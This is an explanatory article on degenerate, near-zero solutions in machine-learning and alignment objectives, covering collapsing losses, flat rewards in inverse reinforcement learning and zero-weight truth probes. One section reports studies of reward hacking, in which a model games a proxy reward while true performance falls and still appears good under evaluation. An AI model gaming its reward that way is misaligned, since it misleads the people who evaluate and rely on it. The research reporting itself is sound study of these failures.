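# Degenerate near-zero solutions in alignment training objectives

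## What it means for a training objective to collapse toward zero

In machine learning, a degenerate solution satisfies the written training objective but carries none of the information its designers wanted. For example, a model trained to give two photographs of the same face the same output can do so by giving every photograph the same output. Similar things happen in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, where developers train models on human preferences, on automatic checks of answers, or on a model's agreement with itself. A reward function can come out as zero everywhere, a probe for truthfulness can end up with no weight, and a model that used to give many answers can end up giving only one. In each case, collapse means that some measurable quantity (a norm, a gap between two scores, a variance, or an entropy) shrinks to zero or near it during training.

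A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step. When the gradient is zero, the parameters don't change, even if the loss is high.

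Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, a score for what the model does. The model here is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out that distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and log k when k answers share it equally, so *e* raised to the entropy gives an effective number of answers. Entropy can fall without a collapse, as when a policy learns to move probability from wrong answers to right ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) applies the effective count to the distinct correct ways of solving a problem. A policy has collapsed when it abandons most of the correct methods it started with.

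### A model with one number

Take a model with a single parameter, w, which multiplies the input. Two views of the same thing, say two crops of one photograph, arrive as the numbers x₁ and x₂, a distance d apart. The designer wants an output that depends on the thing and ignores the view, and so trains for equal outputs. The squared difference is

L(w) = (wx₁ − wx₂)² = d²w².

This loss is never negative, and it is zero at w = 0. Unless d is zero, this is the only minimum. At w = 0, the two views get the same output, as the designer required, but so does every other input, so the output contains no information about the input.

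Gradient descent shrinks w toward zero quickly. The gradient is 2d²w, so one step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − 2ηd²)w. With d = 1 and η = 0.1, each step keeps 80% of w, leaving about 11% after ten steps and about 0.0014% after fifty. More data would not help, because the average of d² over many pairs would take the place of d², and a better optimiser would only reach zero sooner.

The same thing happens with a whole matrix of weights W, as Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, showed for linear networks. If training does nothing except match the views, their equations reduce to

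dW/dt = −W(X′ + λI),

where X′ is the covariance of the views of one image around their average and λ is the strength of weight decay, a steady pull on all weights toward zero. X′ plays the part of d²: W dies away along every direction in which views of the same image differ.

BYOL and SimSiam also train only on matching views, yet they learn useful features. They pass one of the two outputs through an extra network, the predictor, and apply a stop-gradient, which makes the update treat the other output as a fixed target. In the linear version that Tian and colleagues analyse, a constant output still gives a loss of zero, but training does not lead to it unless the predictor or the stop-gradient is removed. A loss can therefore permit collapse without training causing it. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) still describes collapse to constant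 representations as the key challenge in training methods of this family.

### Flat energy surfaces

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the general analysis. An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy, to every pairing of an input X with a possible answer Y. Low energy means the two go together, and the model's answer is the Y with the lowest energy. The simplest loss, the energy loss, is the energy of the correct answer. Minimising it pushes that energy down and does nothing directly to the others. LeCun and Huang (2005), in *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, had warned that this can allow a trivial solution in which every pairing has the same energy. They traced the problem to early attempts to combine neural networks with hidden Markov models, an older speech-recognition technique.

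Whether the flat surface appears depends on the architecture. LeCun and colleagues trained small networks on 200 examples of Y = X², with X between −1 and 1. The energy loss worked for one design, which passed X through a network G and used |G(X) − Y| as the energy. For a given X, the graph of this energy against Y is a V with fixed slopes. Training can only move the V sideways, so once its tip is at the correct Y, every other Y has higher energy.

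Another design fed X to one network and Y to a second, and used the distance between their outputs as the energy. With the same loss, the energy surface went flat within nine passes through the data, because both networks learned to produce the same output regardless of their inputs. Both outputs can shrink together because everything in this design is trainable, as in the one-number model. The V-shaped design uses Y itself in the energy, and no parameter can shrink Y.

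Using a loss that also raises the energy of wrong answers kept the two-network design from collapsing. In the version LeCun's group at New York University describes on the CBLL project page *Energy-Based Models*, the loss raised the energy of the lowest-energy Y at least 0.3 away from the correct one for each X. The negative log-likelihood, the usual loss for probabilistic models, raises the energy of all answers at once and also prevented collapse. It needed fewer passes, but each step required computing the energy at 20 points instead of two.

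A small change to an architecture can also determine whether a loss collapses. Suppose a classifier has a centre point for each class, and the energy of a class is the squared distance from the network's output to that centre. If the centres are fixed and distinct, the energy loss doesn't collapse, because the output cannot be close to two centres at once. But if training can also move the centres, they can merge at a single point that the network outputs for every input, which gives every class zero energy.

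### Margins, and which losses are safe

The perceptron loss partly fixes this. It is the energy of the correct answer minus the lowest energy of any answer, so it is zero whenever the correct answer is lowest or tied for lowest. It does nothing to create a gap between the correct answer and the others, so a flat surface, where all answers tie, has zero loss, and an almost flat one has little or none.

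In practice this has done less harm than one might expect. LeCun and Huang mention a commercially deployed handwriting recogniser that used this loss. LeCun and colleagues suggest that this is because the collapsed solutions occupy only a small part of the parameter space and "nothing drives the system toward them". With d²w², by contrast, every step leads toward zero.

To state what a safe loss needs, write E_C for the energy of the correct answer and E_I for that of the most offending incorrect answer, the wrong answer with the lowest energy. (For continuous Y, only answers beyond a set distance from the correct one count as wrong.) The difference E_I − E_C is the margin, and m is a positive number, the margin that the designer requires. The tutorial has two conditions on the energies and one on the loss:

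1. The model answers a training example correctly if the correct answer has lower energy than every other answer.
2. It answers correctly by a margin m if E_C < E_I − m.
3. Treat the loss as a function Q(E_C, E_I), with the other energies held fixed, over the pairs of energies that the architecture can produce. Minimising the loss will satisfy condition 1 or 2 if there is at least one pair (e₁, e₂) with e₁ + m < e₂ such that Q(e₁, e₂) < Q(e₁′, e₂′) for all pairs (e₁′, e₂′) with e₁′ + m ≥ e₂′.

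Condition 3 requires the loss at some point on the good side of the margin to be lower than at every point on the bad side. The argument assumes that some parameter setting satisfies condition 2 for the given example. Condition 3 is sufficient but not necessary, so a loss that fails it may still work.

The restriction to pairs that the architecture can produce is what lets one loss be good in one model and bad in another. With fixed centres, E_C and E_I cannot both be small, so the flat point at zero is out of reach and the energy loss passes. For architectures in general, the tutorial's verdicts are these:

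| Loss | Formula | Margin with which it satisfies condition 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | E_C | none |
| Perceptron | E_C − min E(Y) | 0 |
| LVQ2 | min(M, max(0, E_C − E_I)) | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, m + E_C − E_I) | m |
| Square-square | E_C² + max(0, m − E_I)² | m |
| Log | log(1 + exp(E_C − E_I)) | any positive margin |
| Minimum classification error | 1 / (1 + exp(E_I − E_C)) | any positive margin |
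| Square-exponential | E_C² + γ exp(−E_I) | any positive margin |
| Negative log-likelihood | E_C + (1/β) log Σ exp(−βE(Y)) | any positive margin |
| Minimum empirical error | 1 − exp(−βE_C) / Σ exp(−βE(Y)) | any positive margin |

M, γ and β are positive constants, and the sums run over all answers, becoming integrals if Y is continuous. The tutorial's table shows the square-square loss with a minus sign between its terms. This must be an error, because the loss would then improve as the wrong answer's energy fell. The definition earlier in the tutorial has a plus sign.

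If the energy surface is flat, so that every answer has energy c, the perceptron loss is zero, its minimum. The hinge loss is m, the log loss is log 2, the square-square loss is at least m²/2, and the negative log-likelihood with β = 1 and k answers is log k. A large enough energy gap between the correct answer and the others can bring these last four losses to zero or arbitrarily close to it, so the flat surface does not minimize them. The hinge loss is a simple case of a floor, a constraint or penalty meant to keep a quantity, here the margin, above a chosen minimum.

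### Three kinds of collapse

The tutorial's conditions concern where the minimum lies. Training can also end near zero when the minimum is somewhere else, and it helps to keep three cases apart:

- *Zero at the optimum*: the collapsed solution minimises the objective or ties for the minimum. Test: put the collapsed solution into the objective and see whether any other solution does better.
- *Drift to zero*: better solutions exist, but the updates lead toward the collapsed one. Test: find a better solution, then see whether ordinary updates still shrink the quantity.
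- *Lost signal*: a quantity near zero removes the gradient, so training stalls. Test: see whether the gradient fades along with the quantity while the objective is still far from its best value.

The plain loss d²w² has zero at the optimum. To change that, add pairs of different things, a distance D apart, and penalise outputs that are too close together for those pairs:

L(w) = d²w² + max(0, m − D²w²).

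At w = 0 the loss is now m. If D is greater than d, the loss falls as w moves away from zero and reaches md²/D² where w² = m/D². Zero has turned from the minimum into a local maximum. (If two views of one thing lie further apart than two different things, with d greater than D, zero is the optimum again. The contrast then has nothing to work with.)

But the gradient near zero is −2(D² − d²)w, so the training signal vanishes as w does. A model that starts at exactly w = 0 stays there, and one that starts very close leaves slowly. Contrastive losses for images, which push the outputs for different images apart, have a related weakness. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) argue in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* that the push fades as the outputs become alike. The effect was modest in their small experiments, where accuracy was 51.6%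 with the contrastive term alone and 55.0% with an explicit regulariser added. When a method has no contrastive term, an explicit floor on the spread of the outputs can matter much more. In the tests Dizayee (2026) reports in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, accuracy was about 19% without such a floor and 89.5% with one.

Noise can cause drift toward zero. Suppose half of the random batches multiply w by 1.5 and the other half multiply it by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average update moves w away from zero. But a typical run gets about equal numbers of each, and 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so w loses about a tenth of its size every two steps. After a hundred steps, about half a percent of it is left.

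Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, worked out when this happens. If a parameter θ follows dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB, where μ is the average growth rate and ζ the strength of the random term, the logarithm of θ moves at the average rate μ − ζ²/2. Zero therefore attracts whenever μ is below ζ²/2, even if μ is positive. For a smooth loss L in one dimension, where θ = 0 is a point that the updates cannot leave, zero attracts if

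L″(0) + ½V″(0) > 0,

where V measures the gradient noise and grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The inequality can hold where L″(0) is negative, which means that noisy training can settle on a local maximum of its own loss. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a defect. The weights they study belong to individual neurons, and in a simplified setting losing the superfluous ones helps the network generalise. Drift to zero is a failure only if the vanishing quantity held something that the designer wanted.

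In reinforcement learning, the training signal usually disappears because the reward hardly varies. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is near zero if the rewards for the model's own answers have a small standard deviation. The signal is therefore as weak when every answer to a prompt fails as when every answer succeeds.

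A model can still change when its training signal nearly disappears. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a 14-billion-parameter model had to fix bugs in whole code repositories and almost every attempt scored zero. Only rare, noisy successes supplied any gradient. Within 30 steps, the entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and the model wrote four tokens (word fragments) where the task needed edits of many lines. The result looks more like drift than a stall, because most prompts gave no signal and noise drove the updates.

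A system can also have both a bad optimum and a lost signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses training that penalises errors and lets the model decline to answer. An extra penalty, the anchor, is meant to keep the model near its starting point. If the anchor is weaker than a certain threshold, a collapsed policy that declines every question scores better than the starting model. As the probability p of answering approaches zero, a factor p(1 − p) shrinks both the reward gradient and the anchor's pull, so the anchor has little effect once the policy has collapsed.

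A smaller learning rate or a larger batch may stop drift toward zero that comes from noise, but neither helps when the optimum itself is at zero. In that case, either the objective has to change or the architecture has to make the collapsed solution unreachable.

### How collapse differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking is a better-known failure of training objectives than collapse toward zero. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) compares two reward functions, the true one and the proxy used in training, and calls the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true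 reward.

In the collapses above, the quantity to watch falls, whereas in reward hacking the proxy usually keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. Features that correlate with the proxy, such as answer length or flattery, rise with it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like a total collapse on the task, because the model still appears good under evaluation.

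Under the formal definition of hackability, a constant reward function, such as the all-zero reward, cannot form a hackable pair with any other reward function because it ranks all policies equally. Skalse and colleagues call such a function trivial. They also prove that on a rich enough set of policies, such as the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. (On finite sets of policies, other unhackable pairs exist.) With all stochastic policies available, a test for hackability alone would therefore reject any non-trivial proxy that misorders policies but pass a fully collapsed reward function.

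*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a borderline case, a model for legal questions whose training rewarded surface features of the text and did not penalize abstaining. The paper proves that the non-committal policy is optimal under such a reward. On a held-out set of 84 questions, the surface features rose after training, while the share of answers in the required format fell by 0.791, which accounts for the entire drop in accuracy. This is reward hacking, because the proxy went up as accuracy went down. It is also a zero at the optimum, because the share of questions on which the model committed to an answer vanished, and nothing in the objective favored committing to one.

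## Reward functions that make every behaviour equally good

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Inferring the reward is useful when people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can specify what makes a performance good. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver has to trade off speed, distance from other cars, lane changes and other factors. They write that they can drive competently but doubt that they could weight these factors correctly.

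The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and for each action a matrix P of probabilities of moving from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that arrives t steps later count γᵗ times as much. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The learner has everything except the reward function, and a candidate reward function explains the expert's policy if no other policy would earn more under it.

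### The condition that a flat reward always meets

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions pass this test. Label the expert's action in each state a₁, let P₁ be its transition matrix, and let R be the list of rewards for the states. The expert is optimal exactly when, for every other action a, every entry of

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

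is zero or more. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward that the expert collects from there on. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the average value of the next state after a₁ with the average after a. The expert is therefore optimal if switching to another action for one step never leads to something better.

If R is zero everywhere, the expression is zero and the condition holds. If every state has the same reward c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ). All next states are then worth the same, so the expression is again zero. Neither calculation depends on the expert's choices, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour.

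The smallest example has one decision and two actions, and the expert picks a over b. The only constraint is r(a) ≥ r(b), which the reward pairs (r(a), r(b)) = (5, 1), (0, 0) and (7, 7) all satisfy. Seeing the expert make the same choice again only repeats this inequality. In larger problems too, multiplying a valid reward function by any positive number gives another valid one, so every solution can shrink toward zero without breaking a constraint. The zero reward is tied with all other valid rewards at the optimum, and which one the solver returns depends on how it breaks ties.

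### Maximising the gap

Ng and Russell call this degeneracy a key issue and propose choosing the reward that best distinguishes the expert's policy from others. For each state, they subtract the value of the next-best action from the value of the expert's action, then maximise the sum of these gaps. In the two-action example, the sum is r(a) − r(b), which is zero for a flat reward and positive for any reward that is higher for a than for b.

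However, the gap can grow without limit, since (10, 0) has a larger gap than (1, 0), and (100, 0) has a larger gap than both. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the standard fix, which is to limit the size of every reward. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the answer is r(a) = 1 and r(b) = −1, with a gap of 2. The problem remains a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), which standard software solves efficiently.

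The slides also include an optional penalty of λ times the total absolute reward, which favours simple functions that are zero in most states. In the example, each unit of reward adds 1 to the gap and λ to the penalty. If λ is below 1, the solution stays at the limit. If λ is above 1, the only optimal solution is (0, 0), so the penalty brings back the collapse that the gap was meant to prevent.

### Margins between whole policies

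Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s). One feature might record whether the car has just hit something, another whether it is in the middle lane. Let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that a policy π can expect. The value of the policy is then w · μ(π), and the algorithm works with these totals:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
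2. Among weight vectors w of length at most 1, find the one that gives the expert the largest lead t over the best of the policies found so far.
3. If t is at most a small number ε, stop. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for w, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The zero vector gives t = 0, so any w that scores the expert above everything on the list is a better solution. Without the limit on the length of w, t could grow indefinitely, as in the two-action example.

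By the end of a successful run, t is close to zero. Abbeel and Ng intend this, because t is the distance from the expert's feature totals to the nearest mixture of the learned policies. When t is at most ε, some mixture earns within ε of the expert's reward, whatever the true weights are, provided their absolute values sum to at most 1. In a simpler version of the algorithm, w is the difference between the expert's totals and a running approximation to them, so the whole weight vector shrinks as learning succeeds. A tiny w still ranks policies exactly as a large multiple of it would. But Abbeel and Ng say their method need not recover the expert's reward function. It is designed to find a good policy, and the final w is poor evidence of what the expert wanted.

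A reward function that puts a margin between the expert's behaviour and the alternatives can also score all the alternatives the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) proves this with an example that has one starting state and three actions, each leading to a different state. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 make the expert's choice optimal but score the other two actions the same, even if one of them is far worse. Castro, Li and Zhang propose collecting demonstrations from people of different skill and maximising the margins between ranks, again with a limit on the length of w. They tested this in a 16-by-16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, a difference that the optimal policy did not reveal. Policies from their method did at least 20% better than those from Abbeel and Ng's, though their method also had ranked demonstrations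 to learn from.

### Required margins and the scale of the reward

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, require a margin and look for the shortest w that achieves it, rather than maximising the margin. The reward of the expert's path must exceed that of each alternative by at least a chosen loss, such as the number of places on the alternative path that the expert did not visit. The required margin is therefore larger for worse paths. The zero vector gives all paths the same reward, which violates this requirement if any path has a positive loss.

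Their algorithm starts from w = 0. The first update compares the features of the expert's path with those of the path that has the highest loss, and moves w toward the expert's features. As long as the two sets of features differ, the learning signal is nonzero at w = 0. In one route-planning test, they trained on two kinds of example path across the same terrain, one that kept to the road and another that kept out of sight. The learned costs produced the matching behaviour in a held-out part of the map.

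The size of the required margin is meaningful only once something else fixes the scale of the rewards. In the two-action example, suppose that r(a) − r(b) must be at least m and that the squared length of the reward should be as small as possible. The solution is (m/2, −m/2), which is (0.5, −0.5) when m = 1 and (0.005, −0.005) when m = 0.01. The second reward is a hundred times smaller, but it ranks the actions in the same order, and the gap between them is the same relative to the size of the reward. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, however, a margin of 0.01 is slight, 2 is the largest possible, and 3 has no solution. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to pairs of answers from a language model and requires a larger margin for nearly tied pairs, so the ratio between the two margins matters more than either number.

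### Slack for imperfect experts

Real experts make mistakes, and then no reward may satisfy every required margin. Ratliff and colleagues therefore add slack variables, which allow a shortfall at a price. With a price C per unit of shortfall, the two-action problem is to minimise

Δ²/4 + C max(0, m − Δ), where Δ = r(a) − r(b).

The first term is half the squared length of the shortest reward with gap Δ. Setting the derivative to zero gives a gap of 2C, or m if m is smaller. With m = 1 and C = 0.01, the learned gap is only 0.02, even though the expert never picked b. The small penalty on slack has turned a firm requirement into a weak preference, and at C = 0 the best reward is flat.

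Now suppose the expert picks a with frequency p in the demonstrations and b otherwise. The gap becomes 2C(2p − 1), capped at m in absolute value. When the choices split evenly, the optimum is exactly zero for any value of C.

A flat reward is correct if the expert does not care which action to take. But a learner can also infer a flat reward from a driver who strongly prefers one road by day and another by night. If the learner's features omit the time, the driver's choices cancel out as an indifferent expert's would, and the driver wrongly appears to have no preference.

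### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) argues that margin methods do badly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. It replaces the requirement that demonstrations be optimal with a probability model. In a deterministic setting, a path's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its total reward, and training picks the reward weights that make the expert's paths most probable. The resulting distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the expert's average features, so it adds no preferences beyond what is needed to match the data.

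Under this model, a reward of zero makes a definite prediction: all paths are equally likely. In the two-action example,

P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

If the expert picks option a ten times in a row, a flat reward gives those choices a probability of 1/1024, while a gap of 2 in favour of a gives them about 0.28. The slope of the log-likelihood is the observed share of a minus the predicted share, which is 1 − ½ = ½ per choice at Δ = 0 and falls as the gap grows. Zero therefore fits the choices poorly, and the updates push away from it most strongly at zero itself, where the contrastive loss in the one-number model lost its signal.

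The model also fixes the scale of the rewards, because doubling them all now predicts a more decisive expert. If the expert picks *a* nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is log 9, or about 2.2. If the expert picks *a* ten times out of ten, the fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so a limit or penalty is still necessary, now to keep the reward from growing. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so (7, 7) fits as badly as (0, 0). When paths differ in length, a constant reward per step does matter, because longer paths collect it more often.

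Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum entropy method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states. For 7,403 held-out trips, they predicted a route from the start and end points and measured how much of the actual route it shared. Maximum entropy matched 78.8% of the distance, Ratliff and colleagues' margin method 75.3%, and choosing the fastest route 72.4%. The margin method had not collapsed, but treating noisy drivers probabilistically gave a better fit.

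Likelihood has its own weakness because it follows the majority. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-action case in which one demonstrator almost always makes the right choice and many others always make the wrong one. With enough poor demonstrators, every maximum-entropy estimate gives a reward that is far from flat but favours the wrong action by a fixed amount. This happens even when the learner knows in advance who the poor demonstrators are and models them as noisier.

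### Comparing the expert with a worse policy

Two recent methods return to linear programming and keep the whole set of rewards that fit the data before choosing one. In the first, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, 2024) use recorded behaviour to estimate the set of rewards between −1 and 1 that make the expert optimal up to a tolerance. This set always includes zero. A tighter tolerance strengthens the guarantee for the expert, but they warn that tightening it too much can leave trivial solutions.

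To choose from the set, they maximise

r · (d_expert − d_worse),

where d is a policy's occupancy, the share of discounted time that it spends on each combination of state and action. The worse policy can simply act at random. Both occupancies sum to one, so a constant reward scores zero. In the two-action example, the expert has occupancy (1, 0) and the random policy (½, ½), which makes the objective half of r(a) − r(b).

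The same framework can use human comparisons of two recorded trajectories. If two people disagree about the same pair, minimising the larger of the two errors leads to a tie, which the all-zero reward achieves. Allowing some slack in the error admits rewards that separate the pair, and the gap objective can then choose among them. If people can say how much better one trajectory is, requiring a gap of δ rules out the tie. Because the rewards have a fixed range, δ has a fixed meaning.

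Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 10 states and two actions, where one action had a true reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9 in every state. Over 200 runs for each sample size, it generally came closer to the optimal behaviour than a maximum-likelihood method. A tighter tolerance did better than a looser one, and graded comparisons helped more than plain ones. These problems are tiny, but the near-equal rewards make them a fair test of whether a method can preserve a small difference in reward.

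The 2026 method drops the assumption of a single good expert. Each demonstrator has an upper limit ε on how far they fall short of the best possible reward, and a candidate reward function must satisfy all the limits at once. Rewards cannot be negative and must sum to one. This excludes the all-zero reward function but not the constant one, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues again maximise a gap, this time between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy.

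They also describe a penalty for rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. It requires any action that no demonstrator took to fall short of the best available value by at least δ. If the expert in the two-action example never picks b, the constraints combine to

r(a) − r(b) ≥ δ − ε.

This guarantees a minimum margin, but only if δ is larger than ε. If the demonstrator is allowed too much error, a reward that makes every behaviour equally good becomes possible again. The penalty also treats an action's absence from the demonstrations as evidence against it, so a good action that nobody knew about counts as a bad one. A third option is to require minimum gaps between particular demonstrators. These gaps add up. If A must beat B by at least 0.1 and B must beat C by at least 0.2, the reward must separate the best policy from the worst by at least 0.3.

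This requires knowledge that a practitioner may not have. The limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls must be correct, or they can exclude the right reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. The baseline must also be worse than the demonstrators, because otherwise maximising the gap favours rewards that rank the baseline above the demonstrators. For language models, they propose using the model before fine-tuning as the baseline.

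Their first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. When each added demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall dropped from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty, while the shortfall for maximum entropy dropped from 0.594 to 0.330. When each demonstrator knew only a single, different portal, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, compared with 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. A constant reward would score zero on this measure because it makes every policy optimal. The low numbers are therefore good evidence only when combined with the gap objective, which keeps the reward from being flat.

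The second experiment does penalise a constant reward. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from them to score sequences of tool calls. The test measured how often it scored the correct sequence above one with at most one mistake. The new method did so 70.2% of the time on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy, which fitted the reward to the demonstrators' mistakes, did so only 32.3% of the time, below the 50% that a constant reward would have scored.

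## Unsupervised truth probes and the zero-weight solution

A constant reward fits any demonstration because the constraints only compare one action with another. Methods that look for truth inside a language model without labelled examples have a similar weakness, because they only compare the model's internal states with each other. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads some property of the text from them. Training a probe for truth normally requires statements that people have marked as true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that avoids such labels because people make mistakes and may not notice a model's errors. CCS instead uses the fact that the probabilities of a statement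 and its negation sum to one.

### The consistency and confidence losses

CCS starts with yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It appends "Yes" to make one text and "No" to make another, runs the model on both, and records the activations x⁺ and x⁻. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe computes

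p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where θ is a list of weights and b an offset. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for its two outputs, training minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss and the second is the confidence loss.

| Outputs (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
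| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Burns and colleagues add the consistency loss and the confidence loss together because each has a degenerate solution by itself. A probe can match a perfect probe's consistency loss by outputting 0.5 for everything, or its confidence loss by assigning zero probability to both answers to every question.

The collapsed probe does not minimize the summed loss. If the probe gives the same output p to every input, the total is (2p − 1)² + p². Its minimum is 0.2, at p = 0.4, which is twenty times the loss at (0.9, 0.1). The confidence term also provides a learning signal at zero. For outputs σ(s) and σ(−s), the total is σ(−|s|)², which falls with an initial slope of ¼ as s moves away from zero in either direction.

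Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss does not determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

### Two routes to an output of one half

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, took the collapse apart. Their probe has no offset, so it outputs 0.5 exactly when θ · x = 0. For this to hold for every activation in the training data, one of two things must be true:

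- θ has zero length.
- θ has some length but points in a direction in which the data do not vary, so that every product θ · x is still zero. Such directions form the null space of the data.

For example, if each activation has three numbers and the third is always zero after the averages are subtracted, the probe θ = (0, 0, 1) has length one and outputs 0.5 for every example. Such null directions are common because activations often have more dimensions than the training set has examples.

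A short calculation shows where the consistency loss leads when it acts alone. Near zero, σ(z) is about ½ + z/4, so the loss is about

(θ · (x⁺ + x⁻))² / 16.

This is the loss d²w² again, with the sum x⁺ + x⁻ in place of the distance d. Gradient descent shrinks θ along every direction in which these sums vary and leaves it unchanged along the rest. A randomly initialized probe therefore keeps mainly the components of θ along which the sums are close to zero. These directions include a good truth direction, because the activations of a statement and its negation cancel along it, but also any direction in which the activations hardly vary.

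### Blocking both routes

If the confidence term only served to prevent collapse, blocking both routes to collapse by other means should make it unnecessary. To test this, Schouten and Bloem restricted θ to length one and used a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions that a dataset occupies, to remove the null space before training.

They first ran ordinary CCS on nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of the language model Llama-2-7b and 30 random starting points for each probe. For the ablation they kept only the five datasets on which CCS had worked well. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over starting points.

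| Training objective | Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | City locations | Amazon reviews | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, both terms | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 | 87 ± 0 |
| Confidence only | 100 ± 1 | 96 ± 8 | 98 ± 4 | 94 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 |
| Consistency only | 66 ± 11 | 64 ± 13 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |
| Consistency, unit length | 62 ± 9 | 66 ± 12 | 72 ± 13 | 65 ± 11 | 61 ± 7 |
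| Consistency, null space removed | 65 ± 11 | 65 ± 14 | 77 ± 14 | 72 ± 13 | 63 ± 9 |
| Consistency, both alterations | 59 ± 7 | 74 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 | 64 ± 9 | 58 ± 7 |
| CCS, both alterations | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 87 ± 1 |

Accuracy depends mostly on the confidence term, which was supposed to be a safeguard. Without it, average accuracy over the five datasets fell from about 96% to 65%, and adding both alterations left it at 64%. Forbidding a probe of zero length therefore did not make up for the missing term. The alterations did no harm when the confidence term was present, so they cannot be the cause of the low accuracy. Dropping the consistency term lowered accuracy by only about two points on average, though results then depended more on the starting point.

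### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that low consistency loss means little in a direction where the activations are all small. Every output there is near 0.5, so the two probabilities sum to nearly one whatever the statements are about. Removing the null space eliminates only the directions with exactly zero variance, so directions with very little variance remain.

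The consistency loss can favor a useless direction for a unit-length probe. Along one direction, a typical pair has the projections θ · x⁺ = 2 and θ · x⁻ = −1, so the statement and its negation fall on opposite sides of zero. Along another, both projections are 0.1, so the probe gives the two contradictory statements the same answer. The consistency loss is 0.022 for the first direction and 0.0025 for the second, about nine times lower.

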